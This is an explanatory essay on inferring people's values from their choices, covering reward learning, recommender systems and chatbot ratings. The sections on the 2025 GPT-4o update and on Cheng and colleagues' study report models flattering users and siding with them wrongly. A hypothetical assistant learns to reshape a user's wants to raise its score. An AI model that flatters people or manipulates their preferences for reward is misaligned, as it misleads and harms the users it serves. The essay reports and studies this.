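Even if the observer knows that Ruth pursues what she wants, and does it well, he may be unable to tell her basic wants from her instrumental ones.

Ruth is moving house a few boxes at a time. On Saturdays she can work an overtime shift, which is worth 4 to her, or visit her friend. Whenever she visits, he goes back with her afterwards and helps with the boxes. We can ignore discounting, since it all happens on the same day. Here are two hypotheses about what she wants:

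- On the *boxes hypothesis*, the visit is worth 0 to her and the help is worth 10. She visits only to get the help.
- On the *company hypothesis*, the visit is worth 5 and the help is worth 5. She would like to see him anyway.

The visit and the help are worth 10 together on either hypothesis, which is more than 4, so both hypotheses predict that she will visit. If she sometimes chooses at random, as the Boltzmann rule allows, they predict the same proportion of visits, because the rule uses only the totals. The observer could watch her for a thousand Saturdays without learning anything about how the 10 divides between the visit and the help.

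Then her friend hurts his back and can't lift anything. On the boxes hypothesis, a visit is now worth 0, so Ruth will work. On the company hypothesis, it is worth 5, so she will still visit. The hypotheses' predictions differ only in a situation the observer has never seen, and Ruth's choice in that situation would show whether she values her friend's company or only his help.

This kind of ambiguity doesn't always matter. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that an observer needn't choose between two reward functions if both lead to the same result for his purpose. A program that only reminds Ruth about her Saturday plans can work equally well with either hypothesis as long as her friend stays healthy, but the choice of hypothesis matters for a program that rearranges her life when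 circumstances change.

Travel researchers have the same problem when a city closes a road or introduces a toll. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a reward function that reproduces drivers' current routes may still predict poorly what happens after a closure. They find only limited evidence on how well the methods work when a network actually changes, or when researchers apply a model from one network to another.

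### Reward shaping

The house move is an example of reward shaping, which programmers use deliberately. A program learns slowly if it gets a reward only for reaching a distant goal, so they add smaller rewards along the way. This can go wrong. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

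Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards without changing which behaviour is best. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For every step from a state s to a state s′, we then add:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1, so the extra reward is the rise or fall in potential. A cyclist who rides in a circle therefore gains no extra reward overall. Any two routes with the same start and finish get the same total extra reward, so adding it doesn't change which is better. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

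To apply this to Ruth, we can give a potential of 5 to the state of having visited her friend and 0 to every other state. Starting from the boxes hypothesis, we get:

| Step | Boxes hypothesis | Added by shaping | Shaped reward | Company hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth visits | 0 | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| He helps with the boxes | 10 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| She goes home without help | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
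| She works overtime | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The shaped reward matches the company hypothesis on every step Ruth takes while her friend is well. The two differ only about going home without help, which never happens while her friend is well. Skalse and colleagues note that an observer can assign any reward to a step that is impossible in the environment he is watching.

Shaping is harmless as long as we attach the rewards to steps and keep all of them. When the friend hurts his back, the shaped reward for a visit is 5 − 5 = 0, so the shaped rewards predict that Ruth will work, as the boxes hypothesis does. But an observer might take the 5 as what seeing her friend is worth to her, and then use it in a world where something different follows the visit. That observer has dropped the −5 and will wrongly predict that she keeps visiting.

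On the shaped version of the boxes hypothesis, Ruth enjoys the visit but is disappointed by the same amount if she has to go home without help. She will therefore make the same choices, in any environment, as someone who cares only about the boxes. The two hypotheses are equivalent if wants are only dispositions to choose. If a want can also involve finding something attractive, they may describe different people, but no behaviour of this kind would show the difference.

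### Watching someone in different circumstances

The most direct way to tell the boxes hypothesis from the company hypothesis is to see what Ruth does after her friend's injury. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) work out how much an observer can learn from such changes in circumstances.

They begin with a single environment and assume that the person chooses according to a version of the Boltzmann rule with a known amount of randomness. If there are n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so her behaviour gives the observer only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. The value of a state is the total reward the person can expect from there onwards. The observer can choose any value for each state and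 find exactly one reward function that fits both these values and her behaviour. He therefore can't tell from her behaviour how much of each option's appeal is immediate and how much comes later.

Watching the person in a second environment gives the observer more equations. If the same reward function applies in both environments, and actions have sufficiently different consequences in each, the observer can work out the rewards, except for a constant added to all of them. This constant doesn't affect what the person does.

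Suppose the Boltzmann rule applies to Ruth with a β of 1. Before the injury, both hypotheses predict that she will visit on 99.8 per cent of Saturdays. Afterwards, the company hypothesis predicts 73 per cent and the boxes hypothesis only 2 per cent. A few weeks of observation after the injury would probably be enough to tell the two hypotheses apart.

Her choices after the injury show only the combined value of the visit and going home without help. To conclude that the visit is worth 5, the observer must assume that going home is worth 0. Cao and colleagues' theorem requires environments that differ more than these do. It also assumes that the reward for an action in a given state stays the same when the action leads to a different outcome. This assumption rules out a hidden −5 that appears only when the help doesn't come.

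Observing choices at two levels of patience can also help. When Ruth chose dinner over overtime with a discount factor of 0.9, we learned only that overtime was worth at most 1.9 times as much to her as dinner. If we also saw her choose overtime with a discount factor of 0.2, we would know that it was worth at least 1.2 times as much, which would rule out the mistaken conclusion that she likes dinner and hates overtime. But people can't change their discount factors on request, and two people who differ in patience may also want different things.

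*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an observer who can put someone in any environment needs surprisingly few of them. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. This is encouraging for someone who studies simulated agents, but nobody can arrange Ruth's life this way to find out whether she would abandon a friend.

All these results also depend on the person's wants staying the same, which List's dictators give us reason to doubt. The injury may remove the friend's help but also give Ruth a new reason to visit, because she feels sorry for him or thinks that friends should visit when someone is hurt. Her visits would then show that she cares about him now, but not what she wanted when he was carrying her boxes. Even exact mathematical results may be unreliable in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that if two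 environments are too similar, small errors in estimating someone's behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

### Separating altruism from a person's own rewards

Changing the company someone keeps can have the same effect as changing the environment. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this to distinguish what people want for themselves from their concern for others. In a group of two, their formula for a person's total reward is:

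R = (her own reward) + λ × (the other person's reward)

The number λ is her level of altruism. It is 0 if she ignores the other person, 1 if she cares about them as much as herself, and negative if she wants them to do badly. In a larger group, λ multiplies the average of the others' rewards.

Suppose Ruth takes a Sunday shift, which gives Nadia a day off that is worth 4 to Nadia. Ruth may dislike the shift, valuing it at −1, but give other people's benefit a weight λ of 0.5, so that taking it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1 to her. Or she may have a λ of 0 and like Sunday shifts, valuing them at 1. To tell which, we can see whether she also takes a shift for Martin, to whom the day off is worth only 1. She will refuse if she dislikes the shift, because taking it is now worth −1 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 to her, but she will accept if she likes Sunday shifts, because it is still worth 1.

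Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that, under certain conditions, seeing each person in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine everyone's λ exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. In tests on simulated agents, where an error of 1 is what random guessing would be expected to produce, their best method had an error of 0.024 for altruism when it saw several groups and 0.352 when it saw only one. Another of their methods did nearly as well with one group (0.059) as with several (0.040), but was less reliable in larger games. In a simulated kitchen, they could design a partner with almost any chosen level of altruism, even though all the chefs they had observed were slightly spiteful.

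They have not tested the method on people, and two of its assumptions fit friendship badly. The agents must know each other's rewards, which is reasonable for old friends but not for new ones. Each agent must also have the same λ for everybody. Ruth might take a shift for her friend that she would refuse to take for Martin, even if both men would benefit equally. The method would have to attribute this to a difference in how much they gained, or to a change in how much she liked the shift, when the real reason is that one of them is her friend.

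### A known zero

An observer can also work out Ruth's whole reward function, including any additive constant, if in every state she has an option that he knows is worth exactly 0 to her, such as going home and doing nothing. This follows from Cao and colleagues' formula, which leaves one unknown for each state. The option worth 0 supplies one equation for each.

In the house-move example, suppose Ruth can turn down her friend's help after a visit and go home alone. How often she does this shows how much the help is worth compared with 0. With a β of 1, she will turn it down about once in 22,000 visits if it is worth 10, and about once in 149 if it is worth 5. Once the observer knows what the help is worth, he can in principle work out what the visit is worth too, though he would need an enormous number of Saturdays.

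This method fails if the option assumed to be worth 0 is actually worth something else. Suppose the company hypothesis is true, but Ruth would feel so awkward about turning down her friend's help that going home alone is worth −5. Accepting the help is then worth 10 more than refusing it, so she almost always accepts. An observer who assumes that going home alone is worth 0 will conclude that the help is worth 10 and the visit nothing, and so that Ruth sees her friend only for his help with the boxes. But she accepts partly because she is reluctant to hurt his feelings.

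### Assumptions about limited thinking

Another approach is to put limits on the planner. According to theories of resource rationality, people make good use of their limited time and mental effort. Someone who follows a rule of thumb may be choosing sensibly, given the extra time and effort that thinking harder would take. On this assumption, we can reject the explanation that Ruth carefully works out what she wants and then does the opposite, because that would be a poor use of her effort. The same assumption also accounts for a chess beginner's losing moves.

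With a precise assumption about how far ahead someone thinks, we can infer what she wants for its own sake. If we knew that Ruth never considered what would happen after a visit, the help with the boxes couldn't be her reason for going, so a visit would show that she valued her friend's company at more than 4 points. If she does think ahead, this inference is a mistake. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods tacitly assume that people consider only immediate rewards. Such a method would attribute all 10 points to Ruth's visit itself, including those that come from the help.

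Researchers can also estimate limits of this kind from the same data they use to infer wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work on inferring people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sightedness. This works only if the researcher has listed the right biases in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we could in theory explain many more biases as good uses of limited thinking in the environments where our ancestors lived. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that such explanations assume people have roughly the same goals as evolution. Ruth may have a bias that helped her ancestors have more children without wanting children herself.

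### Asking people

The obvious solution is to ask Ruth whether she would still visit her friend if he couldn't help with the boxes. Her answer can separate the two hypotheses without waiting for an injury.

What we learn from asking her depends on the options we give her. If we ask whether she prefers a visit followed by help or a day of overtime, we will learn only what we already knew from her behaviour. Skalse and colleagues point out that two reward functions can rank every possible sequence of events in the same way, in which case no number of comparisons between sequences can distinguish them. We need to ask her about a visit with no help afterwards, so we have to know which wants we are trying to separate before we ask.

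We also have to assume that Ruth can predict what she would do and that she will tell us the truth. She may never have thought about her friend apart from his help, or she may not want to admit, even to herself, that the boxes matter more. The experiments on fairness suggest that some people prefer not to find out this kind of thing. An answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. We learn something from it only because we assume that people usually try to say what they want, and not the opposite.

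That is a reasonable assumption, but people's answers aren't always stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles after researchers gave them an argument for one of the answers. The change may have been an improvement, since people can learn from a good argument. But a machine that relies on Ruth to say which of her choices are mistakes must choose between what she says before hearing such an argument and what she says afterwards.

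### Caring about things nobody can observe

In the house-move example, the observer can at least see whether Ruth gets what she wants, since he can see the visit and the boxes. Much of what people care about is harder to see. Ruth wants her friend to be sincere, but nobody can observe his sincerity directly, so she infers it from his messages, his manner and what he has done for her in the past.

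Wentworth calls the difficulty this creates for machines the "pointers problem", in *The Pointers Problem*. People's values concern the things in their model of the world, such as trees, other people and other people's feelings. Statisticians call these things latent variables, because we have to infer them from what we observe. For example, we value someone's happiness, and a smile is evidence of it, but what looks like a smile may be a grimace. Even a perfect reasoner can't always tell from the evidence whether someone is happy.

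This matters for inference because two different sets of wants could lead Ruth to make the same choices. On the first, a visit is worth 10 if her friend is sincere and 0 if he is pretending. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he is sincere when he sends a warm message and a 20 per cent chance when he sends a cold one, so she expects a visit to be worth 9 after a warm message and 2 after a cold one. On the second, she cares only about the messages, and a visit is worth 9 to her after a warm one and 2 after a cold one. Either way, she visits after warm messages and works after cold ones, since overtime is worth 4.

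An assistant that had learned she cared about messages might help by making his messages warmer. She would visit more often, and her life would improve by the assistant's standard. But she would be in the same position as the businessman whose family only pretended to love him.

Behaviour can still provide some evidence, because people sometimes try to find out the truth. If Ruth could learn for certain whether her friend was sincere after a cold message, she would visit if he was and work if he wasn't. This would be worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 on average, compared with 4 if she simply worked. She should therefore be willing to give up something worth up to 1.2 to find out, while someone who cared only about messages wouldn't give up anything.

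In practice, though, she can only get more evidence, perhaps by asking a mutual friend. An observer could then suppose that she wants warm messages and a good word from the mutual friend. We would find this explanation strained, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that we can't reject it from her behaviour alone. If, as Pettit thinks, a real friend must also be someone who would stand by her in circumstances that never arise, then some of what she wants will never produce any evidence.

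Other wants don't affect behaviour. Wentworth gives the example of someone who hopes that a person who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life. She may never find out, and nothing she does could make any difference, so her choices can't show how much she cares. A machine learning her values would have to guess this from what else it knew about her. De Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that much of what people care about doesn't show in their actions, and that a machine has to predict the rest of their values from the limited sample their actions provide.

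Asking people what they want doesn't remove the difficulty, because their answers also depend on their estimates. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. If one of these worlds contains a genocide in a remote country but none of the pictures show it, she won't mark that world down. If she ranks a world low only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, the machine may learn that she wants massacres to stay out of the news. It could avoid this by drawing her attention to the genocide, but only if it had already learned that she would care.

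A person's model of the world may also be wrong. For example, she may want ghosts to be happy, though there are no ghosts. If the machine uses her model, it will share her mistakes, but its own better model may contain nothing that corresponds to what she wanted. One reader of Wentworth's essay replied that we shouldn't look for a general method of translating between the two models, because the right translation depends on what the person would endorse. People have some experience of this, since they often discover that something they valued wasn't quite what they had thought.

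Sincerity may be a case of this kind. Suppose Ruth's friend stays in touch partly because he is lonely, is fonder of her on some days than on others, and has never asked himself whether he would stand by her. A machine might have all this information and still be unable to determine whether he is sincere in the sense she cares about. Ruth might not know either until she had thought about what she meant by "sincere".

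## What happens when AI systems are trained on what people choose?

Companies already train recommender systems and chatbots on what people click, watch and approve of, without a reliable way to infer what people value. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender system predicts clicks, while its designers hope to learn preferences. People often click without thinking, so their clicks may not reflect their preferences.

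Suppose Ruth spends an hour every night watching short videos. She may wish she watched for only ten minutes but carry on anyway. Her behaviour is then a poor record of what she wants. Or she may want the full hour, even when she thinks about it calmly, and slowly lose touch with her friend without minding. In that case the company has understood what she wants, and we have to ask whether it is good for her. A desire theorist can object to the first outcome as easily as anyone else, so only the second is a problem for the desire theory. Most of the evidence about social media concerns the first.

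### What users say about their feeds

In February 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting which ones each user would reply to, repost or linger over. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. Its 806 participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then read all of these in random order and said of each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

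Milli and colleagues found that users valued the political tweets in Twitter's ranking less than those in the chronological list, by 0.18 standard deviations, a small but clear difference. The political tweets in Twitter's ranking were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, however, users slightly preferred Twitter's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one. An engineer who looked only at time spent would have had no reason to suspect that users liked the ranking's political tweets less.

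In a newer study of the same site, now called X, Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the answers with the users' feeds (Stanford, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, 2026). Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed than posts that agreed with them. Bernstein's explanation is that people respond both to posts they agree with and to posts that anger them, and platforms treat both responses as a desire for more.

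This is weaker evidence about wants than Milli and colleagues' survey, because someone may want to see a post that conflicts with her values. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, mention people who want to see misinformation so that they can discuss it with friends and relatives who believe it. In their experiments, with 141 and 250 participants, they re-ranked people's feeds by values the people had chosen. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, averaging 0.06 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. People could often tell which feed followed their chosen values, though this was harder when they combined several. This shows that people can express wants that differ from those their clicks suggest, but not that the new feed would be better for them.

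Asking people what they want also has problems. Milli and colleagues built a feed for each participant from the ten tweets they rated highest out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as in Twitter's feed. If people benefit from hearing their opponents' views, giving them the feed they ask for may make them worse off in this respect. The result may partly reflect the small choice of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them.

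### Impulse and judgement

If a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* to introduce a model of how a platform can make the same mistake even if it is only trying to please its users.

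In the model, a person has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side, and what the thoughtful side wants counts as her real preference. Suppose Ruth is looking at videos. Each one is worth v to her on average while she is still interested, and W is the value of what she could be doing instead. After each video there is a probability q that she is still interested. There is also a probability p that the video hooks her, so that she goes on to the next without deciding to. On average:

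Videos per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit to Ruth = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the videos she is glad to watch. The second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Each of these leaves her worse off by W because she could be doing something else.

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If nothing hooks her, she watches five videos and gets a benefit of 3. The company then tries two changes:

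| Change | Videos per visit | Benefit to Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 |
| Videos hold her interest longer (q = 0.875) | 8 | 4.8 |
| Videos hook her more often (p = 0.75) | 8 | 0 |

The company sees the same increase from five videos to eight in both cases. If it makes the videos any more compulsive, Ruth will expect opening the app to leave her worse off and will stop using it. She will then go from eight videos to zero, after every earlier change had seemed to be an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only how compulsive its content is, the setting that keeps people longest gives them no benefit.

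Videos that are harder to stop watching can also be better. Suppose the average value of a video rises by 0.8 × p. With a p of 0.5, Ruth watches six videos and her benefit rises to 4. With a p of 0.8, she watches nine but her benefit falls to 2.2. Her benefit therefore rises with the number of videos she watches at first and later falls, and the company can't tell from that number when this changes.

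In the model, Ruth's considered judgement counts as what she really wants. We can therefore use it to explain how a company can misread people's wants, but not to determine whether someone who calmly decides to watch videos all evening is making a mistake.

### Using a product and wishing it away

Choices can mislead even when people have thought carefully about them. In an experiment described in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They then drew an amount at random and offered it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. They also asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone taking part at their university to give up the app together.

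| Average answer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

By their own valuation, TikTok users would be $24 better off on average if the app disappeared from their campus, but an economist who used only the first row would conclude that it was worth $55 to the average user. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked why people kept using an app they wished others would leave too, the most common answer was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 40 per cent of these TikTok users and 76 per cent of these Instagram users.

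These students may be choosing sensibly rather than on impulse. A student may open TikTok because she would rather be on it with everyone else than be the only one off it. She may also prefer that nobody used it, but she never has that option, so no record of her own choices could show that preference. Both preferences are among her desires, so a desire theorist can explain what has gone wrong.

Users were divided. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have been glad to see everyone leave the platform. Only 5 per cent of respondents said they would prefer a world without the Maps app, so general irritation with phones doesn't fully explain the answers. But college students use social media heavily and live close together, so the fear of missing out may be weaker among other people.

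### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chatbot developers use ratings more than clicks. Ratings can mislead too, even though a rating is a judgement about an answer and not just a reaction to it, as an update to ChatGPT showed in April 2025. OpenAI released the update, to its model GPT-4o, on 24 and 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

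During training, OpenAI scores answers on several measures, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. For this update it had added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. To take invented numbers, suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main measure and a flattering one 0.5, so training favours the frank answer. If users' ratings add 0.5 to the frank answer and 0.9 to the flattering one, the totals are 1.3 and 1.4, and training favours the flattering answer. OpenAI thought something similar had happened, with its new measures together weakening the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

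OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery. It decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of its own mistake, not the result of a controlled experiment. The update included several changes, and OpenAI thought each might have contributed. It also said that ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

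OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. That suggests one way ratings can misrepresent what people want. Ruth might enjoy each compliment and still not want an adviser who compliments her whatever she does, and a company that asks her only about single answers won't learn this.

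### Advice in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how flattery affects people who ask for advice. They first tested 11 leading models, which on average approved of users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 online forum posts in which readers had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51 per cent of the time.

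They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants chatted with a model about a real quarrel of their own. Those who got a flattering model felt 25 per cent more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes, where willingness to make amends fell by 28 per cent in one experiment and 21 per cent in the other. Yet participants rated the flattering advice 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted its source more and were more inclined to go back to it.

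The experiments compared support with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. In the third experiment, nobody had heard the other person's side of the quarrel. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them being less willing to apologise would be no loss.

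Even where an apology was due, the high ratings could mean different things. Suppose Ruth forgets her friend's birthday, they quarrel, and she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. If she wants an honest opinion and mistakes flattery for one, she gives a high rating to something she didn't want. She is like Harsanyi's patient Ron, who asked for the wrong medicine. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair", which is some evidence for this explanation. But if Ruth wants only to feel better, her rating is accurate, and what she wants may be bad for her. A desire theorist can still say that she wants to keep her friend more than she wants reassurance. The experiments would support the theory's critics only if some participants wanted reassurance most, even after thinking about what they might lose. Cheng and colleagues did not test for this.

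Ruth's friend may also deserve an apology whether or not apologising is good for Ruth, and he doesn't get to rate the advice. Martin, who secretly gives himself fewer night shifts, might be delighted with a chatbot that told him he had earned the rest. His rating would be a good measure of what he wants, but it would leave out the colleagues who work the extra nights, and so would any further ratings from him.

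### Chatbots and loneliness

If people use a chatbot for company, does the time they spend with it show that it is good for them? *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked.

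People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for initial loneliness. They also spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone whose month was going badly for other reasons might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

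The random assignment gives better evidence about the chatbot's design. People used the expressive voice most, for 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but for the same amount of use they were less dependent and slightly less lonely with it than with text. This doesn't support the view that the most engaging design is the most harmful. The advantages of voice faded with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice.

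Participants' loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, but so did the time they spent with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, either change might have been due to the holidays or the season. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a study that addresses this problem by assigning some people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, and others to play word games. The researchers also planned to check whether the first group would keep using Replika after the study more than the second kept playing the games, and predicted that it would not. This comparison can show whether a companion is unusually habit-forming, but even someone who keeps talking to Replika for years may do so because it comforts her or because she has stopped looking for friends. To tell which, we would need to know what happened to the rest of her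 life.

The case of Peter, who badly wants friends and has never been able to make any, shows why this matters. If Replika makes him less lonely and he still looks for friends, it has helped him by almost any standard. If it leaves him content and he stops looking, it has much the same effect as the pill that removes the desire for friends, and theories of welfare will disagree about it in the same way. His loneliness score might be equally low in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

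### Would later choices be better evidence?

After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a natural correction if the trouble comes from impulse. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, Ruth may watch too many videos once she starts, but she decides whether to open the app by considering what she will get from it. If she stays away, the company learns something it couldn't learn from the length of her visits. Milli and colleagues describe work on recommender systems that use people's return visits in this way.

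Return visits are weaker evidence of satisfaction when people come back because everyone else is there. A student caught in the situation that Bursztyn and colleagues describe might open TikTok every day for four years. She would look like a very satisfied user, however carefully she had thought about each visit.

But people's behaviour is sometimes better evidence than their complaints. Someone who says social media is worthless may rely on it to hear about parties, and she will find this out if she quits while others stay. About 90 per cent of users in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment placed some positive value on having access while others used the apps. Persuading one student to give up Instagram might well make her life worse. Answers to a survey of values may also reflect how people would like to see themselves. Someone can sincerely rate humility above pleasure and still enjoy celebrity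 gossip, and it isn't obvious that a feed without gossip would serve her better.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form preferences while answering a question, so even a careful question may not uncover a settled preference. In a well-known experiment, people liked a medical treatment more when researchers described its results by how many patients survived than when they described the same results by how many died. A company that asks users what they want in the long run may therefore influence their answers by how it words the question.

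### Systems that change the wants they are scored on

So far we have mostly assumed that the system doesn't affect what people want. If it does, it can improve its score by changing their wants as well as by satisfying them.

Suppose an assistant's score each evening is the strength of the want it satisfies for Ruth. Her want for her friend's company has strength 8, but he is free on only three evenings in ten, so trying to arrange dinner scores 2.4 on average. Her want for short videos has strength only 1, but they are always available. If the assistant is trained to get the highest score each evening, it will try to arrange dinner. But suppose three weeks of watching videos would raise her want for them to 4. Over a year, the assistant would score 876 by trying to arrange dinner every night and 1,397 by showing her videos every night. If it is trained to get the highest score over the year,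 it will learn to show her videos. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

Long-term scores may therefore correct for moments when Ruth acts on impulse, but also strengthen the assistant's incentive to change what she will want later.

In 2024, Micah Carroll, who also worked on the Twitter study, and several colleagues formalised this problem. Earlier models usually gave a person a single, fixed reward function. In theirs, the reward function can change with the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can affect. The designer then has to decide which of the person's reward functions to use. If we score the whole year by what Ruth wanted at the start, the videos are worth only 365 and the assistant should arrange dinners. But the same rule would count against an assistant that introduced her to opera, even if she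 came to love it and was glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules and found that each either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.

Ruan (2026) concludes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that if a system helps to create the wants it satisfies, economists can no longer treat people's choices as independent evidence of their welfare. The same doubt applies to the woman who came to want only her household routine after her family refused her an education. But an AI system could adjust what it shows to each person and learn which adjustments worked.

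There is less evidence that current systems change people's lasting wants than this argument might suggest. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering advice changed what people wanted to do about a quarrel and made them more inclined to ask for such advice again, but the researchers measured these effects straight after a single conversation or reply. Milli and colleagues found that users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets that Twitter's ranking favoured. They also cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. That experiment couldn't detect slower changes, such as people learning to write angrier posts because these reach more readers.

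Kanwal and Tran think designers should accept that AI systems will influence people's wants and try to govern how the systems do it. Parents and schools shape children's wants deliberately, and we would think badly of them if they didn't. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should change people's wants only in ways those people endorse on reflection, with a sound understanding of the facts and without manipulation. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) also warn about paternalism. They distinguish guidance a person has asked for, such as help keeping to her own long-term goals, from goals a developer sets on her behalf.

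Ruth might ask her assistant to limit her to ten minutes of videos a night, for example, and it could refuse when she begged for more. This works well as long as she still knows why she wanted the limit. If a year of videos has also changed how she thinks an evening should be spent, she may calmly and sincerely ask the assistant to remove the limit.

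## What could an AI system learn instead of preferences?

Ruth wanted a limit on videos last year, but now she calmly asks her assistant to remove it. The assistant can't decide whether to do so by consulting her preferences, because they have changed and a record of them would leave out her reasons. Some researchers think AI systems should learn those reasons, the standards that a good assistant meets, or what it takes to do well at an activity such as friendship. An older proposal is that AI systems should work out what people would want if they knew more.

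All of these alternatives depart from common practice. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers about aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation. These figures may be too high for the field as a whole, because Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and considered only later work that cited them. They also tried to classify each paper's idea of values as "thick" (rich in social context) or "thin", but two readers of the same paper agreed only about 53 per cent of the time.

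### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the usual approach, which they call "preferentist", because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. An assistant that has learned only that Ruth prefers dinner with her friend to overtime can't predict whether she would also give up the shift for dinner with a colleague, or whether a long phone call with her friend would do instead. If it had also learned that the friend had had a bad week, and that Ruth thinks a good friend turns up, it could make a reasonable guess about both.

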